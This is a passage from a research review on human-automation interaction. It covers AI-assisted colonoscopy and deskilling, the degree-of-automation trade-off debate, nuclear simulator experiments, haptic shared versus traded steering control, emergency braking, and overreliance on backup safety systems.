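Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% after it, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the data are compatible with a slight or a very large decline. After the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

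The centres chose at random which later colonoscopies were done without AI, so doctors could not have reserved the AI for their most difficult patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to come in before or after the centres introduced AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also had no comparison centres without AI. If detection had fallen by three points in similar hospitals that never introduced AI, the AI would account for only half of the decline.

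Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They kept performing colonoscopies throughout, including some without AI, and the decline appeared within three months. In the 2025 meta-analysis, people who stopped practising altogether took about six months to lose half the accuracy they had gained from training. Habits could change much faster. A doctor used to the computer pointing out growths may search less carefully when it is off, and could presumably correct this quickly once aware of it.

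The researchers' wording allows for this. Their title refers to "deskilling", but they conclude that AI may have had a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Testing the same doctors after several weeks without AI could help separate the explanations, because a habit should disappear sooner than a lost skill returns.

Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment that the study is "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. But the researchers themselves stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research, according to the press release on Scimex, a science news site.

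*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic, calling the study "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Long-term improvement with the AI switched on would be good for patients, but it would not contradict Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors could find more adenomas than ever with the AI and still find fewer than they used to without it, and only an unassisted test can rule that out.

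Doctors in the endoscopy study still did the work by hand while an AI analysed the same images. In that respect, the study resembles occasional assistance more closely than the pilot studies do. If the doctors' unassisted performance really fell, keeping a person in control is not enough to preserve skill in every part of a task. But the AI helped with the search throughout each assisted colonoscopy, while emergency braking does not intervene on most trips.

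### Which skills does occasional assistance put at risk?

Drivers who get only occasional assistance still practise ordinary driving, including the mental work that Casner's pilots had handed over to a computer, but they don't practise recovering from near-accidents. To recover from a skid, a driver has to recognise that the car is sliding, choose a response and carry it out within a few seconds, with no warm-up. Ordinary driving gives better practice at the physical part than at the recognition and the choice, which are the kind of mental skills that seem to fade faster.

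Of these results, the pilots' responses to stall warnings in Casner and colleagues' experiment come closest to such a recovery. Most of the pilots made only one of the two responses, despite their extensive experience of ordinary flying. But they were also reading a false airspeed, so confusion may explain their trouble better than forgetting does.

How much practice a driver loses to automation depends on how often they would otherwise have had to recover from danger themselves. Someone who would skid once in ten years gets almost no practice with or without assistance, and may never have mastered the skill. A racing driver, or a robot operator who works close to obstacles all day, has much more practice to lose.

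How much practice drivers lose also depends on the filter's margin. Suppose a driver makes 20 hard stops a year, one of which would end in a collision without help. A filter that acts at the last moment would take over only that one and leave the driver 19 chances to practise. A more cautious filter that takes over 12 of the 20 would prevent the same collision, but it would also take over 11 stops that the driver would have managed alone.

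## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, participants coped worst with the failure when the machine had been doing everything. If that holds generally, the more work a machine does, the harder its failure is to handle. To test this across cockpits, power plants and cars, researchers need a common measure of how automated a task is.

### Stages, levels and degree

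In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In a hospital, a machine might flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver a drug through an automatic pump. The hospital can automate each stage separately, so a doctor might choose the treatment unaided after a fully automated diagnosis.

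Each stage also has a level of automation, which is how much of that stage the machine takes over. If the task is choosing a treatment, a machine at a low level offers the doctor several options, one at a higher level picks an option and goes ahead unless the doctor vetoes it, and one at the highest level acts without the doctor's input. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) presents this scheme as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, based mainly on the consequences for human performance.

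Wickens and his colleagues later combined stage and level into a single "degree of automation". Other things being equal, a machine has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage or extends into a later stage. This gives only a ranking, and some machines can't be ranked against each other. One machine might make a complete diagnosis and stop there, while another makes a rough diagnosis and also suggests a treatment. The first works at a higher level, but the second extends into a later stage, and the scheme has no rule for weighing level against stage.

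### The 2014 meta-analysis

Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes this "lumberjack effect" as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

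Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the results, giving tied ranks to conditions whose results did not differ significantly.

For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and operators recover from a failure significantly worse at the highest degree than at the other two, which tie, tau is −0.82. Tau is the same whether the operators are one second slower or one minute slower, so the averages below show how consistent the effects were across experiments but not how large.

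| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance on taking over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is weaker. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for taking over and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The awareness results also conflict, with five experiments finding a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The researchers counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, which makes it harder to separate awareness from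 performance.

On the other hand, counting results as ties can hide real harm to performance. Metzger and Parasuraman saw detection drop when their controllers' aid missed a conflict, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the meta-analysis counted their experiment as showing no effect.

### From informing to choosing

Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for a point where the drawbacks increase sharply. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose an action. In these, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance in normal operation rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

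They explained this with the "generation effect" from memory research, which is that people remember things better if they produced them themselves. Operators who choose each action build up an understanding of the situation that is still useful when the machine stops, unlike operators who receive a ready-made choice. They recommended that designers who worry about recovery keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. But they rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because every increase seemed to bring some risk.

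The figure of −0.90 appears to be the average of only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how well people took over. Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach ran both. In one of them, people took over worse at higher degrees of automation even though their awareness was no lower. The proposed explanation does not predict this. The boundary between informing and choosing is a reasonable hypothesis, but other groups need to test it.

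An experiment with a simulated weapon system gives some indirect support to the idea that more automation makes failures harder to handle. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the decision to fire to them than when the computer did everything. Faster monitoring should help a person notice a failure, though it is not the same as recovering from one.

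### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that such results apply to professionals in control rooms. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can reliably predict performance in one from experiments on the other.

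Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three followed operating procedures on a computerised system, under one manual and three automated conditions. While each crew was testing the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve stuck open. The fault mattered again during a later disturbance and once more after the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant.

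Crews did not handle the fault significantly worse at higher degrees of automation, and their reported workload was no lower. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already presented this result, apparently from an experiment run in 2002, alongside other simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In another experiment, automated procedures made normal work more efficient but had no effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. Most of the participants were engineers, who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

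A 2009 study looked for operators falling out of the loop while automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine, but concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. These studies make it hard to defend a universal rule that more automation makes failures harder to handle, although each has weaknesses.

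### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most basic objection is that the valve failed, while the procedure system that helped the crews kept working. A working navigation system may help a driver cope with a flat tyre, but that doesn't show how the driver would cope if it gave wrong directions.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, a questionnaire that asked operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported more difficulty with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight. The experiment also did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not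 compare gains there with losses when automation failed.

Their last objection was that eight crews might be too few. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They considered the awareness questionnaire suitable for experienced operators and pointed out that the meta-analysis had also accepted indirect measures of awareness. They also suggested that people may rate new automation poorly because they are not used to it, which could explain the crews' own reports.

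The added data make a large effect on these crews less likely. They do not resolve the objection about the valve, because a larger sample of the same kind of fault still provides little evidence about wrong advice from the procedure system.

### What counts as a failure?

Skraaning and Jamieson took up this objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, such as a loss of power. A broad one covers anything unexpected the automation does, which makes it hard to agree on what an experiment has tested.

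They proposed three categories of trouble. Elementary failures are faults inside the automation. Systemic failures arise when something the automation depends on, such as a sensor, goes wrong. Breakdowns in interaction happen when, for example, the automation changes mode without the operator realising.

On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, the autopilot worked as designed but steered by positions from the faulty receiver. Under a narrow definition the autopilot never failed, although the officers had good reason to think it had. Experiments rarely reproduce this kind of problem. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) classified the failures in studies of automated driving and found only two studies that included a systemic failure.

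The stuck valve in the nuclear experiment falls between the two sides' descriptions. The procedure system was working properly, but it stopped because it could not continue while the valve was open. The crew could presumably tell from this that something was wrong. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously so that operators would notice. A procedure system that silently skipped a step would be a harder test, and closer to the failures that people missed in the complacency experiments.

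Crews also faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so they may have come to expect one. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. Even so, a crew that expects a fault is in a different position from one that faces its first fault in years.

The type of failure probably explains more of the disagreement than realism does. Balfe et al. (*Impact of Automation*) studied another complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruptions. At the highest level of automation, performance also varied least from person to person. Automation that keeps working during a disruption can help people handle it, so these findings don't contradict the claim that people struggle when the automation itself fails.

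Realism may still matter, since professionals have training and procedures that students lack. The available studies can't isolate its effect, because the nuclear experiment differed from the laboratory ones in its participants, task, failure and measure of awareness. Researchers could test the same professional crews on two faults, a stuck valve and a wrong instruction from the procedure system, at each degree of automation. If only the wrong instruction caused more trouble at higher degrees, failure type would be a better explanation than realism.

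More recent evidence from driving is also mixed. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of workload with partial automation, while others found levels similar to manual driving.

### Can transparency reduce the cost?

If operators struggle because they don't know what the machine is doing, a better display might help. Researchers call automation "transparent" when it shows its goals, the reasons for its choices and what it predicts will happen next. An air traffic control aid might recommend that an aircraft turn left, and show which other aircraft the turn avoids and how far apart the two will pass. If the controller can see an aircraft that the aid's explanation leaves out, they have grounds to reject the advice.

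In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) presented transparency as beneficial, based on an experiment with an imperfect aid of this sort. Later reviews have found that transparency can improve awareness and help people recover from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied transparency in nuclear simulators, think the field has become too enthusiastic about it.

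Operators also need time to benefit from transparency. A controller may have a minute to study a recommendation, but a driver cannot read an explanation during an emergency stop. The arrows in Oh and colleagues' racing simulator appeared only once a correction had begun. A display for this kind of assistance would have to inform the driver beforehand, perhaps by showing which obstacles the car has detected, or afterwards, by explaining why it braked.

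### Where does occasional assistance fit?

Suppose someone drives for 300 hours a year and the car's emergency braking acts once, for three seconds. During those seconds the system decides and acts without the driver's approval, which puts it near the top of the scheme. The driver does all the deciding and acting for the rest of the 300 hours. Judged by its highest stage and level, the braking is as automated as that of a car that controls its own speed on every trip, even though the driving is almost entirely manual when measured by time.

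Neither rating predicts how the driver will handle a failure, because that depends on the kind of failure. If the system misses an obstacle, the driver has been steering and braking all along and may already be reacting. The driver should then do about as well as in unassisted driving, provided that they have not come to rely on the system. If the system instead brakes hard on an empty motorway, the driver suddenly faces nearly full automation, in which the machine has chosen an action and carried it out.

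Emergency braking chooses an action instead of only informing the driver, but that doesn't settle whether it makes failures harder to handle either. The proposed harm comes from operators no longer choosing their own actions, and a driver with emergency braking still chooses thousands on every trip.

Weighting the degree of automation by time does not seem to solve the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning tried something similar with six scenarios from a 1998 nuclear simulator study. The plant's automation included controllers that regulated the process, interlocks that blocked unsafe actions, and protections that kept critical values within limits. They tried to rate the scenarios by how many devices were active and for how long, with and without the operators' own interventions. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula.

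For the car, an average over time would also hide the most important moment, because three seconds of full braking would barely change the average. A useful description would give what share of the time the system acts, how strongly it changes the driver's input, and which actions the driver still performs unaided.

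## Should a machine guide all the time or only outside a limit?

Assistance that acts only near a limit gives the operator no information about itself the rest of the time. A machine could instead help gently and constantly, so that the operator always feels what it is doing. Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly in lane keeping, where a motor can turn the steering wheel while the driver holds it.

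### Steering through the same wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a person and a machine both apply force to the same control, and its position steers the vehicle. If the motor pulls the wheel to the left while the driver wants to go straight, the driver feels the pull and can hold the wheel still, and the machine can measure that resistance. Most of the safety filters described earlier alter the command after it has left the operator's hand, so the operator can't feel the change.

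David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer argued for haptic shared control in 2012, drawing four requirements from the human factors literature. Operators should always remain in control, with smooth shifts of authority between them and the machine. They should get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are. They should also interact with it continuously, and they should perform better or work less hard as a result.

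Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued that forces on a control can meet all four. The designer decides how stiffly the motor holds the wheel to a target angle. The machine steers alone if the stiffness is high enough, the driver steers alone if it is zero, and any level in between is possible. As long as the motor is weaker than the driver, the driver can overrule it. Drivers can also respond to a force by reflex. In one of the group's experiments, drivers reacted to a sudden obstacle at least 100 milliseconds sooner with haptic assistance than without.

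In a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, haptic steering guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. But drivers hit more objects placed in the middle of the path, because the guidance kept pulling them back towards the middle. Abbink, Mulder and Boer expected haptic guidance to preserve skill and situation awareness, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that it does.

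### Two rules for the force

Continuous guidance pushes the car towards a target, usually the centre of the lane, whenever the car is away from it. In its simplest form, the torque (turning force) on the wheel is *T* = *K* × *e*, where *e* is the car's distance from the centre and *K*, the gain, sets the strength of the guidance.

Bandwidth guidance does nothing while the car is within a tolerance *b*. Beyond that, the torque is proportional to the excess: *T* = *K* × (*e* − *b*). With a gain of 2 newton metres (Nm) per metre and a tolerance of 0.5 m, the two rules give:

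| Distance from the centre | Continuous guidance | Bandwidth guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.6 Nm | 0 Nm |
| 0.8 m | 1.6 Nm | 0.6 Nm |

A driver who likes to sit 0.3 m to the right of the centre has to resist 0.6 Nm of torque from continuous guidance for the whole trip, but feels none from bandwidth guidance. At 0.8 m, where help matters more, bandwidth guidance pushes less than half as hard as continuous guidance. It would need a gain of about 5.3 Nm per metre to match the continuous torque there.

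Some designs use a cruder bandwidth rule that applies the full *K* × *e* once the car passes the tolerance. The torque then jumps from zero to 1 Nm at 0.5 m, and the driver feels a jolt. Real systems usually act on a prediction of where the car will be in about a second if the driver keeps the wheel still.

### The 2015 simulator experiment

Sebastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter compared the two approaches at Delft University of Technology in 2015. They had reason to expect that bandwidth guidance would suit drivers, because earlier research suggested that people correct their steering when they get too close to the edge of a lane rather than trying to stay exactly in the middle.

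Thirty-two people each drove five trials of just over seven minutes in a simulator, on a single-lane road 3.6 m wide with no other traffic. The simulator held the speed at 100 km/h. Participants also pressed a button whenever a red square appeared, which tested their spare attention.

Of the five trials, one had no guidance and two had continuous guidance, at normal and double strength. The other two had bandwidth guidance, which acted when the predicted distance from the centre exceeded 0.5 m. In one of these, the guidance, once triggered, continued until the car was within 0.1 m of the centre. Each driver took the trials in a different order from most of the others, so that practice would not favour one system.

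| Average result | No guidance | Bandwidth | Bandwidth with return to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from centre | 23.0 cm | 21.2 cm | 18.5 cm | 16.3 cm | 14.4 cm |
| Largest distance from centre | 76.5 cm | 59.7 cm | 54.8 cm | 59.1 cm | 55.2 cm |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 35.1 | 33.1 | 29.7 | 27.6 | 24.4 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

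All four systems prevented large errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept drivers a few centimetres closer to the centre the rest of the time, but that matters little in a lane of that width. A more useful measure is how long the car, at its closest approach to the edge of the lane, would have taken to cross it. This was about 2.5 seconds with no guidance or with either bandwidth system, 3.1 seconds with continuous guidance and 3.6 seconds with strong continuous guidance.

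Participants were more satisfied with normal continuous guidance than with the simple bandwidth system, which some found annoying and hard to interpret because it switched on and off. They also responded to the red squares 27 milliseconds faster with continuous guidance. But driving with no guidance scored 0.50 for satisfaction, higher than every system except normal continuous guidance, even though participants rated all four systems as more useful than no guidance.

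When the continuous guidance was strong, some drivers fought the motor and others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go worked well in this simulator, because the strong system alone would have kept the car an average of 15.8 cm from the centre, closer than the average unassisted driver did. But a driver who lets go has become a supervisor, which Abbink and his colleagues wanted shared control to prevent.

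### When the guidance stopped

Near the end of each trial, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, 41 metres before a curve. They were looking for aftereffects, in which people keep steering as if the force were still there. Earlier experimenters had produced aftereffects with a robot that pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. People learned to reach straight despite the push, and when it suddenly stopped, their hands veered the other way.

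The researchers compared this curve with an identical one earlier in the trial, when the guidance was still working:

| Largest distance from centre | No guidance | Bandwidth | Bandwidth with return to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier curve | 44 cm | 42 cm | 37 cm | 34 cm | 27 cm |
| Curve after the shutdown | 46 cm | 46 cm | 48 cm | 56 cm | 68 cm |

Drivers with strong guidance did best while it was on but worst after it shut off, when they were the only group to stray significantly further than unassisted drivers. The effect was brief. With either kind of continuous guidance, people who had been pushing against the motor tended to drift towards the inside of the curve in the first three seconds after the shutdown, as if they were still pushing against it.

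Petermeijer and his colleagues suggested that the aftereffects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. After the shutdown, drivers who had used the strong version came no closer, on average, than 3.7 seconds to crossing the edge of the lane, whereas unassisted drivers had come within 2.4 seconds during the main part of the trial. This comparison is unfair because the first figure is the worst moment in 14 seconds and the second is the worst moment in more than six minutes. In the same curve, unassisted drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from the edge.

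Bandwidth guidance produced no detectable aftereffects, but the test was unlikely to reveal whether drivers had come to depend on it. With the simple bandwidth system, the car was more than 0.5 m from the centre for only 2.8% of the time, or about 11 seconds per trial. When the researchers switched the system off, nothing changed for most drivers. In a harder test, they would have switched it off before distracting the drivers, then measured whether those drivers drifted further than people who had never had the guidance.

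Most drivers with bandwidth guidance did not notice the shutdown, while those with continuous guidance usually did. This supports the argument that constant forces keep drivers informed about the automation. It also shows that Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies to bandwidth guidance. A driver who still believes the guidance works may later take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

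### Truck drivers on a test track

Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues repeated the comparison in a real truck (*Haptic lane-keeping assistance for truck driving*, 2020). The truck was 2.5 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, leaving 55 cm on each side when the truck was centred. Fifteen Volvo employees with truck licences drove at 85 km/h on a test track in Sweden. They drove without assistance and with three systems: simple bandwidth guidance, bandwidth guidance that returned the truck towards the centre, and continuous guidance. With each, they drove one lap normally and one while searching for the largest circle on a tablet.

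When drivers were distracted, they left the lane an average of 1.02 times per section of track without assistance, and 0.33 to 0.38 times with assistance, depending on which of the three systems they used. When they were paying attention, none of the systems significantly reduced lane departures. These results do not establish that guidance helps more when drivers are distracted, because the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.085) and fifteen people are too few to settle the question.

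On a real road, continuous guidance did not improve lane keeping more than bandwidth guidance did, although it had in the simulator. Roozendaal and colleagues suggest that small differences are harder to detect on a real road, and that a truck's lane keeping can improve only a little in such a narrow space. Their drivers were also more experienced than those in the simulator.

The drivers again disliked the simple bandwidth system. It scored −0.13 for satisfaction, compared with 0.30 for bandwidth guidance with return to centre and 0.45 for continuous guidance. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so these drivers did not object to bandwidth guidance in general.

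The torque rules suggest that repeated switching is a likelier cause of the annoyance than the first jolt. Both bandwidth systems started with a jolt when the predicted distance from the centre reached 0.4 m. The simple system applied a constant 1.5 Nm, and the other started at about 1.3 Nm. The simple system stopped as soon as the prediction fell below 0.4 m, so it could switch on and off repeatedly near that point, while the other continued until the prediction fell below 0.15 m. Neither experiment tested the gentler rule in which torque starts from zero at the tolerance, so the low ratings may reflect these designs more than bandwidth guidance in general.

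The drivers tended to keep about 20 cm to the right of the lane centre in normal driving, and seven of the 15 complained that the continuous system guided the truck towards a different position. A designer can move the target to suit each driver, but the preferred position may change with the road and the traffic. Bandwidth guidance avoids this problem as long as the driver's preferred position is within the tolerance.

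### The case against continuous sharing

De Winter and Dodou argued in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011) that researchers had been evaluating continuous guidance on the wrong task. The guidance improves routine steering, but road safety depends on what happens when it is wrong or suddenly stops. If an obstacle appears in the middle of the lane, the guidance may pull towards it just when the driver needs to steer away. The driver then has to decide whether to follow the wheel's pull or resist it.

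De Winter and Dodou also expected people to rely on shared control more than on full automation, because a driver whose car steers itself clearly has to monitor it, whereas a driver with continuous guidance gets used to giving way to the forces on the wheel. They had no driving data for this prediction. Much of their evidence came from motor-learning studies in which constant guidance helped people during practice but left them worse off without it. They recommended help only when a driver leaves acceptable limits, and suggested that in an imminent collision the machine might take over completely and not let the driver override it.

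The 2015 experiment confirmed part of the criticism, since aftereffects occurred and some drivers fought the wheel. But the aftereffects were brief, and they were mild when the guidance was at normal strength. The experiment did not test whether guidance makes it harder to avoid an obstacle.

### Should control be shared or traded?

A broader question is whether a car that can steer itself imperfectly should share control with the driver or trade it, so that the machine steers alone until the driver takes over. Abbink and de Winter debated this in front of their students for about ten years and published their arguments with Petermeijer in 2022.

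Abbink argued that trading control causes the familiar problems of automation, such as lost awareness and skill. Pilots can cope with it because they have extensive training and usually more time to respond, but drivers have neither. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those whose car had been steering itself left the road. Abbink accepted that trading control would be the better choice once manufacturers took responsibility for the car while the automation was on.

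De Winter replied that such a failure, at the worst possible place and with an unprepared driver, is very rare. He also thought the benefits of sharing control were small. In one study on a narrow road, sharing control reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, and a machine can keep a car centred better than a person can. Sharing control also has drawbacks. Drivers may not feel a weak force, so they may not know whether the system is on. They may also drive faster, as they did in the simulator study *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*

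His strongest evidence came from a 2020 simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Drivers met a pedestrian in the road, and the automation steered correctly, did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control, the steering wheel no longer affected the car, so the driver could not interfere. From the results, de Winter estimated how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation was right 99% of the time and steered into traffic the other 1%:

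| Who steers | Collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

In this estimate, letting the driver correct the machine does more harm than good, because drivers prevent few of its errors and spoil many of its correct manoeuvres. But the 99% is an assumption, and the calculation includes only real emergencies. Automation that can take over the steering may also swerve when there is no danger. It would lose its advantage over strong guidance if needless swerves caused more than 45 extra collisions for every 1,000 emergencies drivers meet. Emergencies are rare, so those collisions could be spread over a great deal of ordinary driving, and the study did not measure how often needless swerves would occur.

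Petermeijer pointed out that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged, and that people may learn to steer while thinking about something else. He also rejected de Winter's argument that human error causes nearly all accidents. The law makes drivers responsible for their cars, so accidents count as driver error almost by default.

De Winter and colleagues also describe a newer test-track study by Petermeijer and others, which compared shared and traded control using the same steering program. The program guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control could steer further away without switching it off, but had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control, although both can be annoying.

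### The common ground

The three authors agreed that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. Trading control suits simple, structured roads, where the automation rarely fails and can warn the driver well in advance. Sharing control suits moderately complex roads, where the automation may fail at any moment and the driver must be ready to correct it. In the most complex traffic, the driver should steer without either.

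They present this as a hypothesis, and its boundaries will move as automation improves. It is also difficult to apply, because a single trip can include a motorway, a suburb and a crowded city centre. Switching between trading, sharing and manual driving adds handovers, which are a source of error. The most practical part of the proposal is its focus on time. Trading is reasonable if the system can reliably give the driver enough warning to take over, but otherwise the driver should already be steering.

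### Where does emergency braking fit?

Abbink wanted to leave emergency braking out of the debate. He called it "envelope protection", meaning it keeps the car within safe limits but does not drive it. It acts so late, for example less than 0.8 seconds before a collision, that nobody would keep a foot on the accelerator and trust it to maintain a safe distance. He therefore thought it would cause far fewer of automation's usual problems.

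De Winter objected that Abbink was excluding emergency braking, the best counterexample to his argument. Emergency braking is traded control, and European regulators require it because it saves lives. Petermeijer used the common ground to explain why it works. A computer can tell fairly easily that a crash is about to happen, braking hard is nearly always the right response, and doing nothing guarantees a bad outcome.

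De Winter is right about the classification, but the success of emergency braking does not show that a machine should also do the routine driving. Abbink's point about timing is more important for occasional assistance, although a system that acts late may not prevent a crash. If a car starts braking at 8 m/s² when it is 0.8 seconds from hitting a stationary obstacle, it can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 46 km/h. At 72 km/h, it would still hit the obstacle at about 43 km/h. A system that brakes early enough to prevent that crash gives drivers more reason to rely on it.

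The debate mostly concerned continuous sharing and long periods of automation, and left out much of what lies between them. The paper mentions combining continuous lane guidance with automatic emergency steering, but says this needs more research, partly because the driver's hands may be on the wheel when the machine turns it sharply.

### What a few minutes of driving cannot show

In the 2015 experiment, each person drove for 37 minutes in total. The truck drivers had about 13 minutes with each system, including a lap in which they deliberately tested its limits. These trials can show how people steer with unfamiliar guidance and what happens when it first fails, but not what they do once they are used to it.

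Months of use could change the results in either direction. A 2012 study of adaptive cruise control found that people who had owned it for longer knew more about its limitations, so drivers may also learn where steering guidance fails. But a force that seems helpful for 13 minutes may become irritating over a working day, and a driver who switches the guidance off loses its benefits. The aftereffects were brief after about six and a half minutes of guidance, but they may not be as brief after a year.

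The long-term effect on skill is just as uncertain, and neither Abbink nor De Winter had long-term data on it. Abbink expected continuous guidance to preserve skill by keeping drivers active. De Winter thought it might be worse than trading control, because drivers would have to switch between cars that feel different.

With bandwidth guidance, drivers in the simulator spent 2.8% of the time outside the tolerance when the system was new to them, but that share could change over several months. Some drivers might learn to wait for the push instead of watching the edge of the lane, and would then trigger it more often. Others might find the push unpleasant and steer more carefully to avoid it.

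## Do people come to depend on a safety system that rarely acts?

A driver who expects the car to correct every drift has less reason to steer carefully. Because such dependence may take months to develop, much of the evidence comes from safety devices that people have used for years.

In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked when operators use cockpit alerting systems "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether that is sound practice. They posed these as research questions and did not answer them.

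An altitude alert, for example, sounds when an aircraft approaches or leaves its selected altitude. It is a backup to the pilots' own reading of the altimeter, but if it always sounds in time, pilots may start to wait for it as their main cue instead of watching the altimeter.

Suppose a pilot working alone misses 1 altitude in 100, and the alert fails 1 time in 20. If the two fail independently, both will miss only 1 altitude in 2,000. But a pilot who waits for the alert will miss 1 in 20, which is worse than having no alert. If the alert fails only 1 time in 1,000, waiting for it is safer than flying without it, but much less safe than also watching the altitude.

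Wiener and Curry describe one case that suggests pilots relied too much on a device and another that does not. In the first, a device meant to level the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't notice until they had descended too far. In the second, the 1972 crash near Miami, an altitude alert sounded and the crew did not respond. They were not using the alert at all, so they were not relying on it too much.

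### Behavioural adaptation

People may also take more risks because a safety system is present. Traffic researchers call this behavioural adaptation, a change in behaviour that the people who introduced the system did not intend. De Winter and colleagues give the example of ships, which travelled faster after getting radar in the mid-twentieth century. Behavioural adaptation differs from complacency, because a captain can watch the radar closely and still sail faster.

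The Flemish road safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) asks whether airbags that reduce the risk of injury in any given crash by 25% would also reduce deaths by 25%. Suppose airbags cut deaths per crash by a quarter but lead drivers to have 10% more crashes. Deaths then fall to 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825 of their old level, a reduction of 17.5%. Crashes would have to rise by a third to cancel the benefit.

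According to Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people accept a certain level of risk, and when a safety device brings the risk below that level, they behave less cautiously until they have cancelled the device's benefit. Other researchers think that drivers try to keep the difficulty of the task or their safety margin constant.

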